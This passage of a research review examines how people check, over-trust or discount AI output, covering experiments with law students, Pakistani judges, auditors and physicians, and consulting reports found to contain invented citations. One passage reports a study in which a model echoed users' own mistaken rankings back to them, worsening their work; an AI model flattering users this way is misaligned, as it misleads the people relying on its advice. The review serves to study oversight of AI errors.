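The software, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, recommends whether a file satisfies each requirement and cites passages from the file. It finds each quotation in the original document and copies the words from there, so it cannot show invented ones. A recommendation can still be wrong when the quotation beside it is real, much as a memo can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim.

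The 66 law students in the experiment had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the software's recommendations. They planted no errors, so the students saw only the software's own mistakes. Three research assistants had independently reviewed every case to establish the right answers. The table shows how often each decision was correct.

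| Requirement | Students alone | Software alone | Students with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
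| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students who used the software were also about 26% faster. The percentages imply that, across the 204 case reviews compared in each group, students working alone made about 165 wrong decisions, the software made about 104 wrong recommendations, and students who used it made about 90 wrong decisions.

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the software's mistakes. The students finished with about 14 fewer errors than the software, so they must have corrected about 14 more recommendations than they changed from right to wrong. The pharmacist in the opening example did the opposite and scored below the machine. The students' advantage is small, however, and could be due to chance.

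When the software's recommendation was wrong, students who saw it tended to do worse than students who worked alone, but the benefit of its correct recommendations outweighed this loss.

Few of the files had serious defects, so the experiment provides less evidence about the errors that matter most. Students working alone rejected 8 of the 11 cases whose defects should have barred judgment, and students with the software rejected 9. The software helped more when a creditor had asked for too much money. Students caught 11 of those 18 cases without it and 17 with it.

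The conditions made checking unusually easy. The students had to answer a separate question about each part of a requirement, and they could open the cited page with the passage highlighted. A lawyer reading a memo doesn't have these questions as a guide, and each citation is to a different judgment that may be dozens of pages long. The students also had more than twice as long per case as the court's lawyers, though experienced staff might need less time. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

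### Errors left in finished work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) counted the errors left in law students' finished work. The trial gave 127 students six assignments, including drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Students worked without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval.

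Students' finished work contained three hallucinations when they used Vincent and 11 when they used o1-preview, according to LawNext (2025), a legal technology news site. The term covers invented facts as well as invented cases. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports roughly as many hallucinations without AI as with Vincent, so unaided students apparently made a few such errors too. If the students divided their assignments evenly among the three conditions and finished them all, each condition covered 254 assignments, and at most one in 23 contained a hallucination with o1-preview and one in 85 with Vincent.

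These low counts don't show that the students were good at noticing errors, because the number of errors in the tools' original output is unknown. The students would have removed 45% of o1-preview's hallucinations if it produced 20, but 90% if it produced 110. Vincent's lower count may reflect a more accurate tool, more careful checking, or both.

Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six assignments. The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, while the evidence on accuracy was mixed. A partner who takes a well-organised memo as a sign of careful research could therefore trust AI-assisted work more than its accuracy justified. The clearest gain in accuracy came with o1-preview on an assignment about a single document. The researchers supplied that document, so students had everything they needed to check the answer.

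An earlier trial with GPT-4 found even less improvement in quality. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) reported large and consistent gains in speed, but only slight and inconsistent gains in the quality of students' legal analysis.

### Summaries, highlights and late revisions

Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz designed a trial with about 100 law students, published in April 2026. They expected that readers who start from an AI summary might understand the law less well and so be less able to spot a mistake later. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other used it only to edit at the end.

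Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks. Students first had 75 minutes to combine five supplied sources into a memo on an unfamiliar area of property law. They then answered six multiple-choice questions without the sources or AI. Next, they had up to an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem, also without AI. Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

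The students who began with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They also did better on the client's problem after losing access to AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They could still consult their first memos, and the higher quality of those memos may explain part of this advantage.

A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for the group without AI to absorb the material. One of the researchers replied that the sources filled only 12 pages and that this group used 69 of its 75 minutes on average. The researchers don't know how the students divided that time between reading and writing. The trial can show only a limited amount about false authorities, because a student could check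 Gemini's whole summary against the 12 pages and the assignment called for no outside cases.

The final task is more relevant to whether people notice when AI makes their work worse. Revising with Gemini often improved students' weaker memos but made some of the stronger ones worse. The students whose memos got worse accepted the changes even though they had their own better versions in front of them.

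Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. A memo that scores high partly by luck will tend to score lower after revision, whoever revises it, and an unlucky memo will tend to score higher. Both groups revised with AI, so we can't tell from this trial how much the scores would have changed without it.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) was designed so that participants had no opportunity to notice errors. In 2022, 206 students from nine American law schools read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting of important words, some saw both, and some saw neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time from about 22 minutes to 16, while summaries alone made no significant difference. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

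The researchers had started with 100 complaints but used only the 58 whose summaries two lawyers both judged ready to publish. Of the 42 they excluded, nine had summaries that neither lawyer approved. The result therefore shows that good AI assistance can save time without lowering accuracy. A second experiment with the rejected summaries would have been a useful test of whether students notice a bad one.

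Nielsen and colleagues also describe earlier work by Norkute and colleagues, in which two legally trained employees of a publisher reviewed AI-written summaries for correctness and style. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the summary cut the average review time from 148 seconds to 83 and made the reviewers trust the summaries more. The researchers had no numerical measure of review quality, so the reviewers could have been faster because checking was easier or because they checked less.

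### Judges with a chatbot

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. It tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The chatbot retrieves passages from about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites them in footnotes that a judge can open.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lectures on using it. The lectures included warnings about invented citations and practice in checking answers against their sources. Another 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

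Judges with the targeted training submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had the tool but took only the general course. They used a larger share of their prompts to improve or summarise text and a smaller share to ask open-ended legal questions, which the lectures had described as especially prone to hallucination. Training may therefore have reduced judges' exposure to false authorities without making them better at spotting them.

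Taken together, the judges with access used about one prompt in five to ask JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of the judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from them.

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate an increase of 1,848 resolved cases a year, or 6.3%, in courts where about one judge in five had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training. If the increase came only from the trained judges and they had average caseloads, each resolved nearly a third more cases. That seems like a large effect for a chatbot used mainly for research and drafting.

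The researchers found no sign that decisions got worse. The rate of appeals fell slightly. They also had a language model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, compared with 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

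Neither measure would reliably reveal a false citation. An appeal depends on somebody objecting, and in the Californian dispute over the dog, neither side questioned the invented cases before the judge relied on them. The language model compared opinions for clarity, use of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality, and an opinion can do well on all four while citing a case that doesn't exist. The appeal data also cover only the first year, and reversals by higher courts may take several more years to appear.

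Older research on judges and computer advice mostly concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this work, finds no evidence that judges over-rely on the scores, though the good studies cover few tools and mostly American courts. Nielsen and colleagues describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which giving judges a risk score hardly changed their decisions. Judges may find it easier to ignore a score than a draft that supplies the reasoning and authorities for a decision.

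### The missing test of practising lawyers

No published experiment appears to have planted false citations in a legal memo and measured whether practising lawyers find them. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeal court, finds more generally that existing studies measure how often legal AI tools fail but not how likely a reader is to catch the failure. Closing this gap requires measuring both over-reliance and under-reliance for each tool and task.

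A suitable experiment would give practising lawyers a memo with about 40 citations in their own field and ask them to prepare it for filing in their usual time. The instructions would not mention citation errors. The researchers would plant an invented case, a real case that does not support the claim it is cited for, and an overruled case quoted accurately. They could take examples from Liu and colleagues, who have inserted errors modelled on real filings into 1,300 excerpts from briefs to test checking software.

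The memo should also omit a controlling case. Some participants should research the question without the memo, to show how often lawyers miss the case on their own.

Other lawyers should receive the same faulty memo labeled as a junior colleague's work. The trial of ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses lacked this comparison. The researchers would need about 95 lawyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 40% and 60% of a given type of error.

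Studies would also need to record which sources the lawyers opened. Suppose lawyers open 30% of the sources and recognise 80% of the faults in those they open. They would catch 24% of the wrong citations. Teaching them to recognise every fault would raise that only to 30%, while getting them to open twice as many sources would raise it to 48%. If a study recorded only the final catch rate, a law firm could not tell which of these to work on.

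Studies should report results separately for each type of error. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said that misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One said that AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited real cases for principles the cases did not contain. If lawyers caught 90% of invented cases but only 20% of these unsupported citations, they would catch 55% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each. They would catch only 27% with a tool that produced nine unsupported citations for every invented case.

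## Compliance, audit and consulting reports

The opposing side or the judge may look up the citations in a lawyer's brief, but most reports that compliance officers, auditors and consultants sign are never read by an opponent. In the best-known cases of false citations in business reports, outsiders found the errors, sometimes more than six months after publication.

### Who reads the reports

Before a bank accepts a company as a customer, its compliance staff compile a due diligence file on who owns the company and where its money comes from. If a payment later looks like money laundering, an analyst writes a suspicious-activity narrative that explains the evidence to the authorities. Other staff sign control assessments, which judge whether a firm's internal safeguards work, or summarise new regulations for managers. Many organisations also buy reports from consultants. In an early 2026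 survey by the Management Consultancies Association, cited by Raconteur, 76% of member firms used AI for research and about two-thirds used it to generate text.

A due diligence file might cite a real news article about a different person with the same name. In court, the other side would have a reason to point that out, but a bank generally may not tell a customer that it has reported them, so the customer can't correct a misreading of an invoice in the report. A consultant's client has paid for the report and usually wants to use it. Other people affected by the report may have no claim against the firm. For example, Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), for its review of an Australian welfare system, states that "we accept no duty of care to any other person or entity".

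Firms rely on layers of internal review instead. If an analyst, a manager and a partner each have a 50% chance of catching a wrong citation and check independently, 12.5% of wrong citations get through. If the manager and the partner each check half as often because someone has already looked, 28% get through.

| Report | Date of report | Errors became public | Who exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
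| Deloitte, Australian welfare system | July 2025 | August 2025 | An academic and a journalist |
| Deloitte, health staffing in Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | November 2025 | A local news site |
| EY Canada, fraud in loyalty schemes | Late 2025 | First half of 2026 | A detection company |
| KPMG, AI and customer service | October 2025 | June 2026 | A detection company |

### Errors added while formatting the references

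Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the system that enforces job-seeking rules for people on welfare. The final report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, whose enquiry appears in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025). Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law, so the references looked plausible to anyone who knew her work only slightly.

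The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. It used the article to support a recommendation on software design, although, according to the enquiry, the article argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance released as *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). After finishing the review, its staff used AI tools to complete the draft citations from the full source list and format them in a standard style. They also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. The whole team had received training that stressed checking output against the sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

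If that account is right, a reviewer could have checked every reference in the draft and still signed a faulty report, because the errors came in later, during formatting. Formatting seems like clerical work, so a reader may see little reason to check the references again. The academics Nogueira and colleagues interviewed had noticed a similar problem when models polished their drafts and moved citations to different claims.

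Six weeks later, however, the firm's Australian chief executive accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two letters are compatible if staff looked over the output without doing the review that the firm's rules required.

DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that Deloitte had described the errors as poorly transcribed references and had never told the department that AI was the cause. She demanded that Deloitte repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and it did. Raconteur's article on false citations gives the refund as A$440,000, but that was the whole fee.

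Deloitte issued a corrected report in September after a review led by its chief risk officer, and stood by the findings. Its position is plausible for findings that rest on the department's own code, but the firm was judging its own work. The September corrections were incomplete, since DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further corrected version in February 2026.

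### A client that stood by the report

Deloitte's health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador ran to 526 pages and cost nearly C$1.6 million. According to The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, at least four of its citations do not, or appear not to, exist. One citation was to a cost-effectiveness study of a programme to retain rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis and had never had the financial data for it. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author of another invented paper, had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

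A third citation linked to a real article in the right journal, but on a different subject. Few readers would doubt the claim it was cited for, that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress. The two invented cost studies mattered more, because they were cited for claims about which ways of recruiting and keeping staff save money.

Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the plan but had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations. In the statement, reported in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm promised corrections and said they did not affect the findings. The health department also stood by the plan, saying its long-term value lay in a forecasting model that the citations did not affect.

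Government emails suggest how much a client's position differs from an opposing lawyer's. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) describes a draft press reply that officials had marked as approved by Deloitte, followed by a message that the firm wanted a small edit. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the review, and the minister eventually issued a statement she wrote herself.

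A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it could not investigate. The government had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that the regulator does not register, and no accountant the regulator oversees had worked on the plan. Readers who trusted the plan because Deloitte audits companies were relying on professional rules that did not cover this work.

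### Marketing reports with references

The other two reports were marketing material. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, exposed both. It gains customers when such errors make news, so its findings need independent confirmation.

A KPMG report described how companies and public bodies were using AI agents. The Financial Times verified errors in it, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what the report said about them. KPMG removed the report. In a statement quoted in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, the firm said it expected staff to follow its rules on human oversight. How much of the report was produced by AI remains unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's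 *Incident 1563* (2026).

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* lists the report's 45 citations one by one. It judges five accurate and 28 partly wrong, usually because the title was a loose paraphrase. The remaining 12 were too vague to match with a source. In a separate list, GPTZero judged whether the sources it could identify supported the claims. Combining the two lists gives this result:

| Reference details | Source supports claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
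|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partly wrong (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, so correcting every title would have left most of the problem in place. One source mentioned "agents" at a Dutch telecoms company, but they were human employees. Another was a railway's 2019 press release that did not mention AI. However, GPTZero's judgments are sometimes harsh. It marked one citation as only partly supporting its claim because the source was poor, which is a separate issue from whether the source supports the claim.

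The format also made the citations harder to check. The endnotes had no web addresses and often repeated a company's name in place of an author, as is common in consulting reports. A reader who cannot find a source may assume the reference is too short rather than wrong.

Of the 27 citations in EY Canada's report on loyalty schemes, 16 were to nonexistent sources, according to Raconteur's account of GPTZero's findings. A careful reader could have caught another error without opening any source, because the summary valued the whole loyalty-points market at $200 billion, while page 10 gave the same figure for unredeemed points alone.

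GPTZero traced one of the invented sources, a McKinsey report, to a blog post published six months earlier, so the false citation in EY's report was apparently copied from someone else. A newspaper article that mentioned EY's report then ran in more than 60 Australian papers, and three chatbots drew on the report in their answers. Each copy makes a false source look better established to the next person who searches for it, as with the invented case that briefly entered legal databases.

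EY removed the report and said it was not connected to any client work. But its consultants had used the report to promote cybersecurity services, according to International Accounting Bulletin, so its intended readers included potential clients.

Other firms have since faced similar accusations. *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (The Irish Times, 2026) covers marketing reports aimed at the Middle East. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) describes an allegation of up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies. These cases can't show how common the problem is, because GPTZero searches for faulty reports and publishes the ones it finds. It also scans only public documents. Due diligence files and control assessments stay inside the firm, so an outside academic can't notice an invented book in them.

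### Auditors who discount AI advice

The consultants and their reviewers accepted too much, but some experiments with auditors have found the opposite. An auditor checks a company's accounts, including estimates such as how much a bank will lose on unpaid loans. If the bank sets aside too little for those losses, it overstates its profit.

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested how auditors respond when their own firm's evidence contradicts a bank's estimate. An early version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the design. The researchers gave 170 experienced audit staff identical evidence that the bank had set aside too little. They told some that the evidence came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system. They also varied how the bank had reached its estimate. In one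 condition, loan officers used their judgment and various methods. In the other, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly.

When the bank's method looked systematic, the auditors then proposed smaller corrections to the accounts if the contrary evidence came from AI than if it came from people. The source of the evidence made no such difference when the method was visibly subjective. The bank had selected the market data itself, so an orderly procedure did not make its estimate impartial. The procedure seems to have made the estimate more convincing to the auditors, much as good organisation makes a memo more convincing to a reader.

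Discounting also depends on how auditors feel about their own skills. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments by Peecher, Pietsch, Stirnkorb and Yamoah with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Just before working on an audit case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. They then received a specialist's advice. The researchers write for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that they varied how heavily the specialist had relied on AI but kept the specialist's qualifications and conclusion the same.

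Auditors who had written about their weakest skill were more likely to discount a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and they thought the specialist was less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill did not discount the advice, and in the second experiment they gave it more weight than a neutral group who had described their commute.

The advice was good throughout, so the experiments can't show whether the exercise would also make auditors more willing to accept bad advice. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If an exercise cuts under-reliance from 30% to 10% but raises over-reliance from 40% to 60%, the auditors' accuracy rises from 69% to 85%, but they accept six wrong answers instead of four. A firm might reasonably accept that tradeoff for routine estimates but not when checking for signs of fraud.

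### Auditors who take over someone else's test

Auditors can also respond too weakly when a tool has found a real problem. The abstract published by NC State (2025) describes an experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby in which a data-analysis test turned up a warning sign of fraud. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 54% of the auditors who had developed the test themselves said more work was needed and raised the matter with their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it.

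The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for work they did not develop. The test did not use an AI-written report, but someone who receives an AI draft also takes over work they did not do. If the same effect applies, reviewers may be slow to pursue something odd in a draft even after noticing it.

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found more direct signs of automation bias. Auditors used cues from automated tools instead of searching carefully for information, and became less sceptical.

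These findings can be reconciled, because in both cases the auditors took the course that led to less conflict. Those who discounted the AI system's evidence ended up closer to the client's figure, and those who ignored the fraud warning avoided an awkward conversation. Avoiding conflict can't be the full explanation, because correcting the bank's accounts would have caused the same conflict when the evidence came from human specialists. But the pattern suggests that auditors may resist AI output that challenges a client and accept output that lets them finish their work.

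There is much less evidence on compliance, audit and consulting professionals than on clinicians. Researchers have given doctors wrong chatbot advice in a randomised trial and planted dangerous errors in drafts for them to send. The experiments on auditors mostly concern numerical estimates and warnings. None required participants to check a reference or included anti-money-laundering analysts or compliance officers. The Boston Consulting Group study involved consultants but did not count the errors they accepted.

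In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments. Auditors would either complete a task on loan losses themselves or have AI do it, and the second experiment would then measure their judgment on a later task. They chose a first task that AI can complete without help, so the design would test whether using AI worsens later judgment rather than whether auditors catch its mistakes.

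Surveys offer only a rough substitute. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* describes a survey in which 84% of executives trusted AI to be accurate, yet 26% said that AI errors had reached their board or an outside audience. The 26% can include only errors that somebody found.

### What financial and audit regulators ask for

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In June 2024, FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reminded its members that its rules cover generative AI as they do any other technology. A firm that uses generative AI to supervise its business should have policies on the model's accuracy and reliability. The notice created no new requirements, so it added no specific duty to open the sources cited in an AI-written summary.

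Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The guidance gave an example of how a firm might use an AI tool and explained what to document, but added no requirements. In a review published alongside it, the council found that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Without this monitoring, a firm can't tell whether its auditors accept too much or too little of what the tools produce.

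## Training, warnings and changes to how reports are read

Hospitals, law firms and software makers can warn readers that AI makes mistakes, train them, slow them down or mark answers that look doubtful. Researchers have tested all of these measures, though nearly always with wrong advice rather than wrong citations. The results are easy to misread because a measure that leads people to accept fewer wrong answers may also lead them to accept fewer correct ones.

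A measure such as a warning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. The pharmacist in the opening example accepted 81 of the system's 90 right answers (90%) and 8 of its 10 wrong ones (80%), and so got 83 questions right. Suppose a stern warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. Over-reliance falls from 80% to 60%, but the gap is still 10 points, and the pharmacist now accepts 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones and gets only 67 questions right.

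Readers who doubt a claim in a cited report can open the source instead of rejecting the claim. If they do, general scepticism slows them down without making their judgements less accurate.

### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three written cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the one they had not chosen. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who did not see it.

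The students seldom took the advice even without the warning, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the warning could have halved the odds of switching diagnoses or more than doubled them. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was not a mistake, and the trial measured willingness to take advice rather than over-reliance.

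Many readers already know that language models may give inaccurate information. In a survey of 435 students in Saudi Arabia, 75% acknowledged this (Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues, 2026, *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*). A warning that applies equally to every sentence doesn't help them decide which source to open.

A disclaimer did better in an experiment with 400 American crowdworkers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had each person answer two hard LSAT questions, read advice from GPT-4o and answer again. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. Some people saw the advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. Others saw it with colour highlighting the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, or without the final answer, so that they had to work out which answer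 the argument supported. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. The other two measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice but also tended to reduce acceptance of right advice. The reminder's success comes from two questions, and it did not recur when the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. People could also act on the reminder without looking anything up when they were answering LSAT questions, whereas a lawyer who sees it under a memo has to find the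 cases.

Stronger appeals for distrust may backfire. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with help from an AI system whose advice got worse during the session. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, calling for scepticism did not improve participants' performance and tended to make it worse.

### AI literacy courses

A course can explain how and where a system fails in more detail than a one-line warning can. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 19 Estonian students in their last year of school read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. Another 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then tried eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, and four of the recommendations were wrong.

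The students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right recommendations, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Their acceptance rate was therefore 14 points higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones, compared with 25 points higher in the other group. If the same rates held for a system that was right nine times in ten, reading the text would lower the share of correct decisions from 77% to 62%.

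With so few students, the effect on over-reliance could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The text also took only about four minutes to read. Students who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

Longer training has not reliably protected professionals from AI errors either. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training and still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case to diagnose before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Students in both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose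 accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had improved their diagnoses. Every student attended the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

Some results on training are more encouraging. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how school students managed their use of a language model in a science task. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied people who revealed their own mistaken rankings while asking a model for advice. The model tended to repeat the mistakes, which made both its advice and the users' final work worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced the direct copying, but errors still spread through the conversation.

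Training may therefore work better when it teaches a specific habit, such as asking a question without including one's own answer, than when it encourages general vigilance. The Pakistani judges' course fits this pattern, since the trained judges used a smaller share of their prompts for the open-ended questions their lecturers had called risky.

### A traffic light beside the advice

The best evidence that changing the screen can help physicians comes from a second trial by Qazi and colleagues, published as a preprint in June 2026. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

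One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two cues. The first cue, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy on standard medical test sets, shown to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a numerical rating with a coloured light beside each recommendation. The light depended on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for that recommendation. One of the three was GPT-5.1 itself, according to the trial's registration, and the others were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

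| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical test sets |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Reviewers scored the answers much as they had in the first trial. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost after receiving bad advice in the first trial, although the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The interval runs from a negligible benefit to one that would offset nearly all of that loss.

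The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. The cues may have raised scores by about 15 points on the faulty cases and made no difference on the sound ones. They may also have raised scores by 19 points on the faulty cases and lowered them by 4 on the sound ones, by making physicians doubt good advice. The difference matters to hospitals because most of the advice in real use should be sound.

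The trial also can't show which cue worked, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The accuracy figure is a general warning with a number attached. Only the light changes from case to case, so only the light can help a physician pick out the three faulty recommendations. Separating their effects would take four groups: one shown neither cue, one shown only the figure, one shown only the light, and one shown both.

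There is some reason to credit the light with the benefit. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a good benchmark score would have made ChatGPT look more reliable than it was in that session. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also questions whether such scores mean much to the public, using the example of an everyday user told that a model scored 85% on a general knowledge benchmark. Physicians are more used to accuracy figures for diagnostic tests, but a score on other cases still reveals little about the patient in front of them. If the benchmark score produced most of the benefit, however, hospitals could get it at almost no cost, whereas the light requires three extra model ratings for every answer.

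### When the light is wrong

Averaging can hide a correct objection. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets is 80%. If two models are 100% confident in a wrong recommendation and the third detects the problem and gives it 45%, the average is about 82% and the light is orange. A wrong recommendation is less likely to get a green light, because all three models must be 100% confident in it. But this rule also gives many sound recommendations an orange light, so a physician may learn very little from an orange light.

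The light probably performed better on planted errors than it would in a clinic. The researchers had inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes and might not catch them. The other models could make the same mistakes, since developers train these systems on much of the same text. If all three had learned an outdated treatment guideline, they would give the outdated advice a high rating.

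A light also changes which answers people check. If a system gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a doctor checks 30 at random, the doctor will check three of the wrong ones on average. If a light turns red for eight of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones, a doctor who checks only those 17 answers will check eight of the wrong ones. But if the light turns red for only two of the wrong answers, the doctor will check just two, fewer than with no light. When readers check only the flagged answers, the light helps them check more errors only if it flags a larger share of the errors than they would have checked without it.

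Earlier experiments suggest that readers cut back in this way. The Nottingham radiologists missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked, and people who saw a diagram with uncertainty scores clicked fewer links to sources. Qazi and colleagues kept standard safety warnings beside the green lights to discourage this. Given the result with medical students, those warnings probably had little effect.

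A single light for the whole recommendation is also too coarse to flag wrong references, because a correct diagnosis that cites an invented paper could reasonably get a green light.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

In the imaging and dermatology experiments, asking professionals to decide first made little difference to their overall accuracy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found a similar result with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. Some physicians analysed each case before seeing the AI's analysis, and others saw the AI's first. The software then showed the two analyses side by side, marked where they disagreed and criticised each possible diagnosis.

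Physicians scored 82% when they did their own analysis first and 85% when they saw the AI's first, which was not a significant difference. Physicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

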